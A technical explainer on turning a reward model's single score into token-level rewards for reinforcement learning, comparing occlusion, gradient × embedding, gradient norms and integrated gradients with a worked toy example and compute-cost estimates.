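# Gradient and occlusion attribution of reward model scores as token-level rewards

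## How a reward model scores a response, and what splitting the score means

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. A second network, the reward model, reads the prompt and the response and returns one number for the response's quality. An optimiser then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The policy writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the optimiser also adjusts it token by token, so one number has to guide several hundred separate adjustments.

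Since about 2024, several research groups have tried to divide a reward model's score among the tokens of a response by measuring how the score depends on each one. They might remove a token and see how far the score moves, or compute how fast the score would change if the token changed slightly. The result is an attribution, a number for each token's contribution to the score. The attribution methods are mostly older, and their inventors meant them to explain a network's predictions to people. Using the attributions as rewards to train a policy is newer and more demanding, because the policy will change in response to them.

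### From tokens to a score

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Each token enters the network as a vector, its token embedding, which comes from a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Successive layers mix information between positions, and the last layer leaves a vector, the hidden state, at each position. To make a reward model, developers add a small linear layer that turns one hidden state into one number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the last token as the default place to read it from. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, has the formula:

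r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h_last is the hidden state at the last non-padding token, and w and b are learned weights. The score has no upper or lower bound. The model uses the last token's hidden state because each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last one can depend on the entire response.

Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by small amounts, but each token's embedding is a list of real numbers, so the score has a derivative with respect to it. One backward pass through the network computes that derivative for every token.

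The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is

P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimises −log P. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only gaps count. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities where they were. This is awkward for anyone who wants to split a score. A response with a score of 4 might as well have 14, so "this token earned a quarter of the score" has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point. Several attribution methods therefore split a difference between two scores, one for the real response and one for a neutral reference input.

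Applying the linear layer at every position to track the score through a response mostly fails with a standard reward model, because training only corrects the output at the last token. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven standard reward models and measured how often each ranked a pair of responses correctly. They were right 84% to 94% of the time on complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time on the first half of each response, where five of the seven were close to chance. The first halves did contain usable evidence. When Nikulkov added training terms that tie the intermediate outputs to the final one, accuracy on first halves rose from 60.1% to 88.9% for the largest model, but only from 48.0% to 63.5% for the smallest. Someone who wants token rewards from a reward model can therefore retrain it this way, or leave it unchanged and attribute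 its final score.

### Process reward models and judges

A process reward model scores each reasoning step instead of only the whole response. Its training labels sit at the step boundaries and typically mark a step as correct, neutral or incorrect, so training shapes its intermediate outputs directly, unlike those of a standard reward model. This suits mathematics, where a solution divides into steps that someone can label. However, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* that one step can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a low score for the step does not identify which of them is at fault.

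A judge is a language model without a scoring layer. It receives the response with instructions for assessing it and writes a verdict, which a program converts into a reward. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) gives its judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For each criterion, the judge outputs the token True or False, and the response earns the criterion's weight only if the token is True. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the method needs no separate reward model. Because a verdict is one of two words and has no derivative, the method differentiates the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to its verdict.

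### One reward, hundreds of tokens

With a standard reward model or a judge, the whole reward comes at the end of the response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) writes the reward as zero at every token until the response stops, when it equals the reward model's score. This is a sparse reward, as opposed to a dense reward, which gives some reward at every token.

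In practice, each token's reward usually includes another term, −β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the policy gives the token and π_ref is the probability given by a reference copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The term is a penalty when π is higher than π_ref. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, include it in the per-token reward in their training code. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model, but as Chan and colleagues note, it carries no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

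Suppose a policy's 400-token answer to a medical question is sound except for one wrong dosage, and it scores below average. The update then lowers the probability of all 400 tokens, including the good ones. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, describe the same problem in mathematics, where a solution that sets up the problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last step has its good steps penalized too.

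The policy gradient, the formula behind these updates, is correct in expectation even if every token receives the reward of the whole response. A good opening also appears in answers that end well, so over enough samples its penalties and bonuses average out to the right level. But the updates are noisy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the noise as worse where rewards are sparse. A dense reward can therefore make learning faster or steadier, but one that credits the wrong tokens could easily be worse than the sparse reward it replaced.

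Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy alongside a value network, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward that did follow minus this prediction, and it sets the size and sign of the update. (PPO also stops rewarding changes that take a token's probability too far from its old value in one round.) In an example from the textbook, a response ends with a reward of 0.73. The value network predicts 0.45 at an early token and 0.71 at a late one, so their advantages are 0.28 and 0.02. Ignoring penalties, a sparse reward makes the reward still to come the same at every token, so advantages differ only because the value network's predictions do. Token rewards can be used without changing the algorithm. The reward still to come is then the token's own reward plus all later ones, so it excludes the rewards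 for earlier tokens.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses earn 1 and the others 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. This form of GRPO doesn't use token rewards, and researchers have added them in different ways. Wu and colleagues add a token term to the shared advantage. Zhang and colleagues sum the token rewards from each position to the end, much as in PPO, and then normalise across all positions in the group. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) multiply the shared advantage by a weight for each token. The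 weights are positive and average 1 over the response, so the token advantages have the same sign as the shared advantage and average to it.

Splitting the score into token-level rewards is not guaranteed to improve training. Singh and colleagues tested four dense-reward variants on mathematics problems, and none beat plain GRPO at equal training time. Their main example scores a partial solution by sampling continuations from it, which accounted for 91% of all generated tokens. Attribution needs no continuations, so it avoids most of that computation. But even at equal numbers of updates, which leaves computation out of the comparison, the continuation-based reward had mixed results. It led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points in one training recipe and, at low weights, was equivalent to GRPO to within 3 points in another.

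### Three choices inside one method

Turning a score into token rewards requires choosing which output to attribute, which attribution method to use, and how to convert the attributions into rewards. Papers tend to give the combination a single name, which makes it hard to see which of these choices differ between two methods.

The output being attributed can differ from the reward the policy receives. Zhang and colleagues attribute the log-probability of a verdict, but the total they distribute as reward is the rubric weight. Their attributions indicate what raised the judge's probability of True, and their method assumes that this also explains why the response received the weight. That may be reasonable, but a method that directly attributes a reward model's score does not need this extra assumption.

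Attribution methods measure different things. Occlusion measures how the score changes when a token is removed. Gradient × embedding estimates a similar effect from the derivative. Chan and colleagues use the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which indicate how much the final position draws on each token. Koo and colleagues use SHAP, which estimates Shapley values (a token's average effect on the score over all orders in which tokens could be added), and LIME, which fits a small linear model to the scores of partly masked responses. Hu and colleagues look at the training update instead, and estimate whether the score would rise if training made a token more likely at the expense of its competitors. Their method connects the policy to the reward model, so the two must share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens.

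The rule that converts attributions into token rewards can reverse an attribution's meaning. If a token lowers the score of an otherwise good reasoning step, a rule that keeps the attribution's sign would give it a smaller reward than its neighbours. The rule Wu and colleagues adopted uses only the attribution's size, so the token receives a large reward if its effect is large.

| Work | Output attributed | Attribution method | Payout rule |
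|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Reward model's score | Attention in the last layer | Proportional shares of the score |
| Koo and colleagues | Reward model's score | SHAP or LIME | Softmax shares of the score (all positive, summing to 1) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Log-probability of the judge's verdict | Gradient × embedding | Softmax shares of the rubric weight |
| Wu and colleagues | Process reward model's step score | Gradient × (embedding minus null token's embedding) | Shares by absolute size, on top of the step score |
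| Hu and colleagues | Reward model's score | Gradient, compared with the direction of the policy update | Weights on the GRPO advantage |

No two rows match in all three columns, and each training run tests everything in a row together. If Zhang and colleagues' policy improves on plain GRPO, the improvement could come from the gradients, the softmax, or the way their version of GRPO sums future rewards. Koo and colleagues come closest to isolating the attribution method, since they compare SHAP, LIME and attention on the same reward models and spread the score over the tokens in much the same way each time.

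### A scorer small enough to check by hand

A formula with three inputs makes these differences easier to see than a network with billions of weights. Take a response of three tokens. Let x1, x2 and x3 each be 1 when the token is present and 0 when a null token has taken its place. A null token is a neutral filler that keeps the response at its original length; Wu and colleagues use the padding token for this. The score is

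R = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 − 0.5·x3

Tokens 1 and 2 express the same good point. Either one alone adds 1 to the score, and both together also add 1 because the product term cancels the repetition. Token 3 is a flaw that lowers the score by 0.5 whatever else the response contains. The full response scores 0.5, and the empty response, which has three null tokens, scores 0.

The formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, which represent embeddings partway between the null token's and the real token's. Gradient methods need these values, although no text corresponds to them. The toy is otherwise simpler than a real reward model because its empty response scores exactly 0, its flaw does not interact with anything, and it is clear which tokens are good. If two attribution methods give different results on it, noise in the network cannot be the reason.

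## Removing one token at a time, and the one-pass gradient estimate

The most direct way to find out what a token contributed is to take it out and score the response again. Suppose a medical answer contains the sentence "Do not take this with alcohol", and the reward model scores the answer 1.8 as written and 0.3 without the word "not". The word then gets credit for the difference, 1.5. This is occlusion, or leave-one-out, and Wu and colleagues define it as

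I_i = R(E) − R(E_{i←∅})

Here E is the list of the response's token embeddings, R(E) is the reward model's score, and E_{i←∅} is the same list with the null token's embedding, e_∅, at position i. The prompt and all other response tokens stay fixed, including those after position i. The token raised the score if I_i is positive and lowered it if I_i is negative. A value near zero means that replacing this one token hardly changes the score, which can happen because another token conveys the same information.

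As a definition of credit, this has a lot going for it. The subtraction cancels the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, so nobody has to decide what counts as zero. The result also has a meaning in terms of preferences. The occluded response is just another response to the same prompt, so under the Bradley–Terry model the gap between the two scores gives a probability. A gap of 1.5 means that the reward model predicts an 82% chance that a labeller would choose the answer with "not" over the answer without it. (This reading only applies to reward models trained on pairs. A process reward model's score or a judge's log-probability has different units.)

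Occlusion also resembles the advantage that reinforcement learning needs. It compares a token with a blank, much as an advantage compares an action with what the policy could otherwise expect. The occlusion score is the difference between two actual outputs of the reward model, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how the network works inside. The score is hard to dispute if the altered input fairly represents the response without that token. But that is a substantial assumption, because most networks have no built-in way to read a response with a token missing.

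### Deleting, replacing and masking

Deleting a token moves every later token forward by one position. Transformers use position as well as content, so deletion disturbs more than the content of one token. In a text classifier example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07 in the original sentence. Deleting the word "is" raised it to 0.12, while replacing "is" with the vocabulary's unknown-word token raised it only to 0.08. The paper attributes the difference to the shift in positions. This example illustrates the mechanism, but it covers one attention weight in one sentence, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

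Another drawback of deletion is that it shortens the response. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, deleting any token lowers the score slightly, whatever the token contributed. Every token would then receive some credit just for adding length.

Replacement puts something else in the token's position, so the sequence length and the other tokens' positions stay the same. The filler might be a padding token, a mask token, a random word or a vector of zeros, and the result depends on the choice. Wu and colleagues' definition uses replacement and swaps the embedding directly.

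Attention masking leaves the token in place and zeroes the attention weights that point to it, so other positions get no information from it. This needs no filler. Unlike replacement, however, masking can't fully remove the last token of the response, where a standard reward model produces its score. The hidden state at that position starts from the token's own embedding, which the network carries from layer to layer even when no attention weight points to it.

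These operations are easy to confuse. In the conference version of their paper, Wu and colleagues justify their choice of the padding token partly on the grounds that many implementations mask padding from attention. Such an implementation would mask the token, whereas their gradient formula estimates the effect of swapping its embedding. The later version drops this argument and relies on the fact that padding almost never occurs inside a reasoning response.

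Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens from a text classifier's input (deletion, attention masking, a special token, a zero vector, and averaging the prediction over plausible fillers). They found that some put the altered inputs further out of the model's distribution than others. Training on an added copy of each example, with most of its tokens removed and the label unchanged, helped much more than any choice among the five. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Their tests remove large parts of an input, often half or more, so blanking one token in 500 should disturb the model less.

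*SyntaxShap* (2024) found little difference between masking attention to unimportant tokens and replacing them with random ones when explaining the language model Mistral 7B. With the older and smaller GPT-2, random replacement gave slightly less faithful explanations. The ranking of explanation methods was the same either way. However, neither model was a reward model, and individual token scores can still vary when the ranking of methods is stable. That variation matters if the scores become rewards. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and replacement with mask tokens. This is reasonable for comparing explanation methods, but it triples the number of altered inputs to score.

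*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that occlusion users commonly discard the sign by taking the absolute value of the difference, so a token counts as important if removing it moves the output in either direction. This is reasonable for highlighting the words a classifier relied on, but token rewards computed this way don't distinguish tokens that helped from those that did harm.

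### Earlier uses in images and text

An early version of occlusion comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but left a ball in view, the classifier's most probable label was "tennis ball".

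*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classes the procedure as a black-box method because it needs only the network's inputs and outputs. The paper also describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels instead of grey, which Zhou and colleagues used in 2014, within a year or so of the original procedure.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to words. They trained three networks to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, erased one word at a time, and measured the relative change in the loss, −log P(correct label):

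importance = (loss without the word − loss with the word) / loss with the word

(The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its tables only make sense with the order given here.) In their most accurate network, "masterpiece" had the highest importance, 104. Other words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. Erasing "bonehead" from the strongly positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" removed 82% of the loss, giving the word a score of −0.82. Li and colleagues used such cases to diagnose errors, and found that many involved irony, concessions, or a negative word in an admiring phrase.

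Li and colleagues knew the correct label, so a negative score showed that a word had pushed the network away from it. A reward model's score has no correct answer to compare against. If a token lowers the score, the token may be bad, or the reward model may be wrong about it, as their network was about "bonehead". The division in their formula must also be dropped for reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary, and Wu and colleagues use the plain difference.

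Li and colleagues also criticised the alternative of measuring importance by the first derivative, which they thought relied on an "overly strong assumption" that the network's score is a linear combination of its inputs. A decade later, the papers on reward attribution have gone back to the derivative, mainly because it takes much less compute.

### The gradient estimate

Replacing token i moves its embedding in a straight line from e_i to e_∅. Call the difference d_i = e_i − e_∅, and let g_i be the gradient of the score with respect to e_i, a vector with one slope for each coordinate of the embedding. A Taylor expansion around the real token gives the score after the replacement:

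R(E_{i←∅}) = R(E) − g_i · d_i + ½ d_iᵀ H_i d_i

H_i is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to e_i alone, taken at some point on the line between the two embeddings. Putting this into the definition of occlusion gives

I_i = g_i · d_i − ½ d_iᵀ H_i d_i

and dropping the last term leaves the estimate that Wu and colleagues use:

I_i ≈ g_i · (e_i − e_∅)

The estimate takes the slope of the score at the real token and treats it as constant all the way to the null token. It is exact if the score is linear between the two tokens. Otherwise the error is the dropped term, which depends on how sharply the score curves and, for a fixed curvature, grows with the square of the distance. Taylor's theorem guarantees a small error only for small steps, and replacing a token with the null token may not be a small step. The derivation therefore shows what the formula is meant to estimate, but it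 can't show that the estimate is close in a real reward model. The best-known failure is saturation, where the score is flat near the real token and steep further away.

H_i contains only second derivatives with respect to a single token. An interaction between two tokens, such as one making the other redundant, therefore adds no error as long as the score is linear in each token separately. The estimate can then match occlusion exactly, and so miss what occlusion misses.

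The formula only estimates the effect of replacing a token. Deleting a token changes the number of inputs, so no straight line connects the two responses. Differentiating with respect to the attention mask could give a similar estimate for attention masking, but with a different formula.

### Two versions of the formula

Wu and colleagues' method, Process-to-Token (P2T), attributes the step scores of a process reward model to individual tokens. The score of step s depends on all tokens up to the end of that step, R_s = R(E_{≤s}), but P2T attributes it only to the tokens within step s. A token therefore gets no credit for its effect on the scores of later steps. For example, if step 4 is correct because of a definition in step 1, P2T still attributes step 4's score only to the tokens in step 4.

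Zhang and colleagues' Grad2Reward starts from a judge's verdict z on a response o to a prompt x, given a criterion c. Its attribution for token t is

b_t = g_t · e_t, where g_t is the gradient of log p_judge(z | x, o, c) with respect to e_t.

This is the same formula with a null vector of zero, so e_t − e_∅ becomes e_t. The units differ from P2T's. An attribution of 0.69 means that, by the linear estimate, the token doubled the probability the judge gave to its verdict. The algorithm computes these gradients only for criteria on which the verdict was True, so it doesn't identify the tokens responsible when a response fails a criterion. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues also apply the formula to a reward model that scores whole solutions, and there they differentiate the score itself.

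A zero vector looks like a natural way to represent nothing, but *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) objects that using it assumes that the zero vector carries no information. The choice can matter a great deal for an individual token. Take embeddings with two coordinates instead of thousands:

- the token's embedding is (2, 1)
- the padding token's embedding is (0, 1)
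- the gradient at the token is (0.1, 3)

With the padding token as the null token, the difference is (2, 0) and the estimate is 0.1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 0.2. With a zero vector, the estimate is 0.1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 3.2. The token and the padding have the same second coordinate, so it cancels in the first calculation but adds 3 to the second. In general, the two estimates differ by g_i · e_∅, which varies from token to token because the gradient does. Switching null vectors can therefore change how the tokens rank as well as the overall level of the estimates.

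The two papers also derive the formula as an approximation to different things. Wu and colleagues replace one token and leave the others alone. Zhang and colleagues set every token of the response to zero at once. Writing F for the judge's log-probability, they obtain

F(e_1, …, e_T) − F(0, …, 0) ≈ g_1 · e_1 + … + g_T · e_T

and take each term on the right as one token's contribution to the total. This is a more ambitious claim. It needs the slopes to stay constant while the entire response disappears, so interactions between tokens now count as errors. It is also the claim that would justify calling the result a split of the score, since it says that the parts add up to something.

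### Gradient norms

Saliency, an older way of using the same gradient, ignores the embedding and takes only the gradient's size. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes the image version from 2013, which approximates a class's score by a linear function of the pixels and ranks the pixels using that function's weights. For text, each token has a vector of slopes, which has to be reduced to one number. Zhang and colleagues test the L1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the slopes, and the L2 norm, which is the vector's ordinary length.

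In the two-coordinate example, the L1 norm is 3.1 and the L2 norm is about 3.0. Neither depends on the null vector, so using a norm avoids having to choose one. But a norm measures how fast the score could change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction, and there may be no token in that direction. With padding as the null token, the estimated effect of removing the token was only 0.2, because nearly all of the slope lay in a coordinate where the token and the padding were identical. The estimate can't exceed the L2 norm multiplied by the distance between the two embeddings, but in a space with thousands of coordinates it can be far below that limit.

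A norm is also never negative, so it can show that the score is sensitive to a token, but not whether the token raised or lowered the score. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with each option, gradient × embedding beat both norms on three of four benchmarks.

### The three-token scorer

The scorer from the previous section, R = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 − 0.5·x3, gives the full response a score of 0.5. Replacing a real token with a null token changes its variable from 1 to 0, so the difference that multiplies the slope is 1.

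| Token | Score without it | Occlusion | Slope at the full response | Gradient estimate | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good point) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 − x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (same good point) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 − x1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (flaw) | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Occlusion and the gradient estimate agree exactly. The scorer is linear in each variable when the other two are fixed, so the slope is constant from the real token to the null token. The product term causes curvature only when tokens 1 and 2 change together, and neither calculation changes them together. Saliency ranks the flaw first and assigns nothing to the two good tokens.

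The attributions from the first two methods add up to −0.5, although the response scored 0.5 and the empty response scored 0. They suggest that the response contains one bad token and no good ones. The occlusion values are still correct, because either token 1 or token 2 can be removed without lowering the score as long as the other remains. Occlusion's definition doesn't require the attributions to add up to the difference between the response's score and the empty response's score.

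Zhang and colleagues' approximation does require it, at least roughly. On this scorer, the left side of their equation is 0.5 and the right side is −0.5. Each of the three numbers exactly matches the change in score when its token is removed, but their sum is off by a full point from the change when all three tokens are removed. Readers told that a gradient method decomposes a score should check which of these two changes the gradients are supposed to match.

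### What each method costs

Exact occlusion takes one forward pass for the original response and one more for each token. Wu and colleagues train their text models with batches of 256 and sample eight responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, each update uses 2,048 responses. At 500 tokens each, occlusion needs 501 × 2,048 forward passes per update, or about 1.03 million. The gradient estimate needs 2,048 forward passes and 2,048 backward passes. The trainer has to run the forward passes anyway to score the responses, so the estimate adds only the backward passes.

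A backward pass during training computes derivatives for both the weights and the hidden states. Attribution doesn't update the reward model's weights, so it needs only the hidden-state derivatives, and its backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. P2T has a separate score for each reasoning step. In a causal model, each position reads only itself and earlier ones, so the gradient from a step's score to that step's own tokens runs only through that step's positions. An implementation that takes advantage of this can compute the gradients for all steps with about as much compute as one full backward pass.

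A rough calculation converts these counts into GPU-hours. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 trillion operations for 500 tokens. Assume a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, and ignore the prompt. Occlusion then takes about five GPU-hours per update, and the gradient method takes just over a minute. Wu and colleagues train for 500 to 1,000 updates, so occlusion would add at least 2,500 GPU-hours. They call it computationally infeasible. At this response length, I would call it expensive but feasible for a large laboratory. However, the computation grows with the square of the response length, because a longer response needs more passes and each pass is longer. With 5,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, one update would take about 500 GPU-hours with occlusion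 and 12 minutes with the gradient method.

In a causal model, changing token 300 does not affect the computation at positions 1 to 299. A program can therefore store the attention keys and values for each position, reuse those before the altered token, and recompute only the rest, which is on average half the response. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this caching to find which parts of a document a language model relied on for an answer. It reports that caching saves about half of the computation and gives identical results apart from rounding.

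Reusing stored keys and values can avoid more computation for a reward model, since the prompt comes before the response and never changes. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 500, plain occlusion processes about 750,000 token positions per response, while occlusion with stored keys and values processes about 127,000, roughly a sixth as many. This is still far more than the gradient method, which runs forward and backward over 1,500 positions.

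Liu and colleagues speed up leave-one-out further with two approximations. They score whole paragraphs by removing them, then remove single sentences only within the highest-scoring paragraphs. In one of their tests, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences. They also compute attributions with a small model from the same family instead of the large one. Together, these approximations make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some cases.

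Their grouping method would need changes to work for token rewards. It keeps the groups with the highest scores, which suits a search for the passage that supported an answer. In a response with a wrong dosage, the sentence with the error would have a low or negative score, and the method would discard it before scoring its tokens. Keeping the groups with the largest effects in either direction would help, but a sentence with one good half and one bad half could still score near zero. Replacing the reward model with a smaller one is also a problem, because the attributions would then explain the smaller model's scores.

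Regardless of how much compute it takes, occlusion has the practical advantage of requiring only scores from the reward model. The gradient estimate requires access to the weights and enough memory to hold the intermediate results of the forward pass, so it can't be used with a reward model that is only available through a commercial API.

Exact occlusion is also fast enough to check how closely the gradient estimate matches it on a particular reward model. For 100 responses of 500 tokens, it takes 50,100 forward passes, or about 15 minutes on the GPU assumed above. Wu and colleagues' ablations vary the null token, the process reward model and the payout rule, but they do not include this comparison. Their training results therefore show how well policies learn from the estimated attributions, but not how accurate the estimates are.

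## Integrated gradients along a path through embedding space

On the three-token scorer, the occlusion values add up to −0.5, although the full response scores 0.5 more than the empty one. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference in score, apart from numerical error. Gradient × embedding takes one gradient, at the real response, whereas integrated gradients changes a reference input into the real response in small steps and takes a gradient at each step.

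### The formula

Let E be the embeddings of the response and E′ the reference input, which here has a null token at every response position. For any α from 0 to 1, E(α) = E′ + α(E − E′) is a point on the straight line between them. The attribution of token i is

A_i = (e_i − e_∅) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i R(E(α)) dα

where ∇_i R is the gradient of the score with respect to token i's embedding. The estimate that Wu and colleagues use has the same form, except that it takes the gradient at α = 1 instead of the average over the path.

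The attributions add up because of the chain rule. As α increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of ∇_i R(E(α)) · (e_i − e_∅) over all tokens. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the whole change in the score:

A_1 + … + A_T = R(E) − R(E′)

This property is called completeness. The prompt's embeddings are the same in E and E′, so prompt tokens get no credit, and the total credit is the response's score minus the score of the same prompt followed by a nulled response. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) similarly keeps a text classifier's special tokens, such as the separator, in the reference input so that their attributions are zero.

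On the scorer R = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 − 0.5·x3, the straight path sets all three variables to α. The slope for token 1 is 1 − x2 = 1 − α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. Token 2 also gets 0.5 by symmetry, and the slope for token 3 is −0.5 along the whole path. The attributions are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0.5, the score of the full response. Occlusion gave the two good tokens no credit, but integrated gradients does because neither is fully present until the end of the path, so increasing either one still raises the score.

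### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which attribution method is right. If blanking the top-ranked pixels lowers a classifier's score, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may just be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. They therefore started from properties that an attribution method ought to have:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
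- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their insides differ.
- **Dummy:** a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output minus the output for the reference input.

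The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the full increase of 1.

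Many methods satisfy some of the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance. Occlusion satisfies every property in the list except completeness, so by these axioms alone, the choice between occlusion and integrated gradients depends on whether the token attributions must sum to the difference between the input's reward score and the baseline's.

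Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is clearly desirable when someone uses a network's score as a number, for example to set insurance premiums, and not just to pick the top label. A reward is also used as a number, and a trainer who divides a fixed score among 500 tokens needs the token rewards to add up to a definite total.

However, the attributions sum to R(E) − R(E′), not R(E). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that scores near zero, so that the attributions sum to roughly the output. This advice doesn't carry over well to reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary. The leftover R(E′) depends on the prompt and the number of null tokens. A trainer who wants the token rewards to total R(E) has to add R(E′) somewhere, for instance at the last token.

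Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total. Any smooth path from the reference input to the real one gives attributions with the same sum. On the toy scorer, a path that brings in token 1 before token 2 gives 1, 0 and −0.5, and the opposite order gives 0, 1 and −0.5. Economists had already faced this problem when dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants, and the straight-line solution is their Aumann–Shapley method. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs. They acknowledge that the choice between this path and averaging over several paths is somewhat subjective. Averaging can also give interchangeable inputs equal credit, as Shapley values do, and on this scorer Shapley values match the straight-line result.

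### Computing the integral

No one can evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so the algorithm replaces it with a sum over m points:

1. Build the reference input by keeping the prompt's embeddings and putting the null token's embedding at every response position.
2. For k = 1 to m, move every response embedding a fraction k/m of the way from the null token to the real token.
3. Run the reward model on each of these m inputs and backpropagate from the score to the embeddings.
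4. Average the m gradients for each token.
5. Take the inner product of each token's average gradient with e_i − e_∅.
6. Add up the results and compare the total with R(E) − R(E′). If they differ too much, increase m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, which they said was because the system is highly non-linear.

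The position of the points matters as well as their number. With m = 20, the rule above gives tokens 1 and 2 of the toy scorer 0.475 each, and the total is 0.45 instead of 0.5, because the rule samples each interval at its far end, where the slope is lowest. Sampling the middle of each interval gives the exact answer here.

The comparison in step 6 catches numerical error, a check that has no equivalent in occlusion or the one-pass gradient. But the comparison tests only the total, so it can miss errors in individual tokens that cancel out. An accurate integral along an unsuitable path also passes.

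### Paths through real words

Halfway along the straight line, each response token's embedding is the average of its original embedding and the null token's. No text produces these mixed embeddings, and the reward model was not trained to score them. Integrated gradients takes nearly all its gradients from such inputs, whereas occlusion gives the model a sequence of real tokens, though an unusual one.

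Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path near real words. Their algorithm starts at the actual word and picks one of its neighbours in embedding space as an anchor. It adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that does not lie between the word's value and the reference's, adds the adjusted point to the path, and repeats from the anchor. For one sentiment classifier, this reduced the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.227.

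To compare explanations, they blanked the 20% of words with the highest attributions and measured how far the log-probability of the predicted class fell. Their paths beat the straight line in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but nearness to real words may not explain the improvement. Drawing the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about nine tenths of the improvement on IMDB film reviews, and the average correlation between a path's distance from real words and its test result was only 0.32.

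The method keeps completeness in theory, but checking it is harder. Adding points along a straight line makes the sum more accurate, whereas here it makes the path longer, and the error grew. Sanyal and Ren inserted midpoints between neighbouring path points, and three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, with a slightly worse result on the blanking test.

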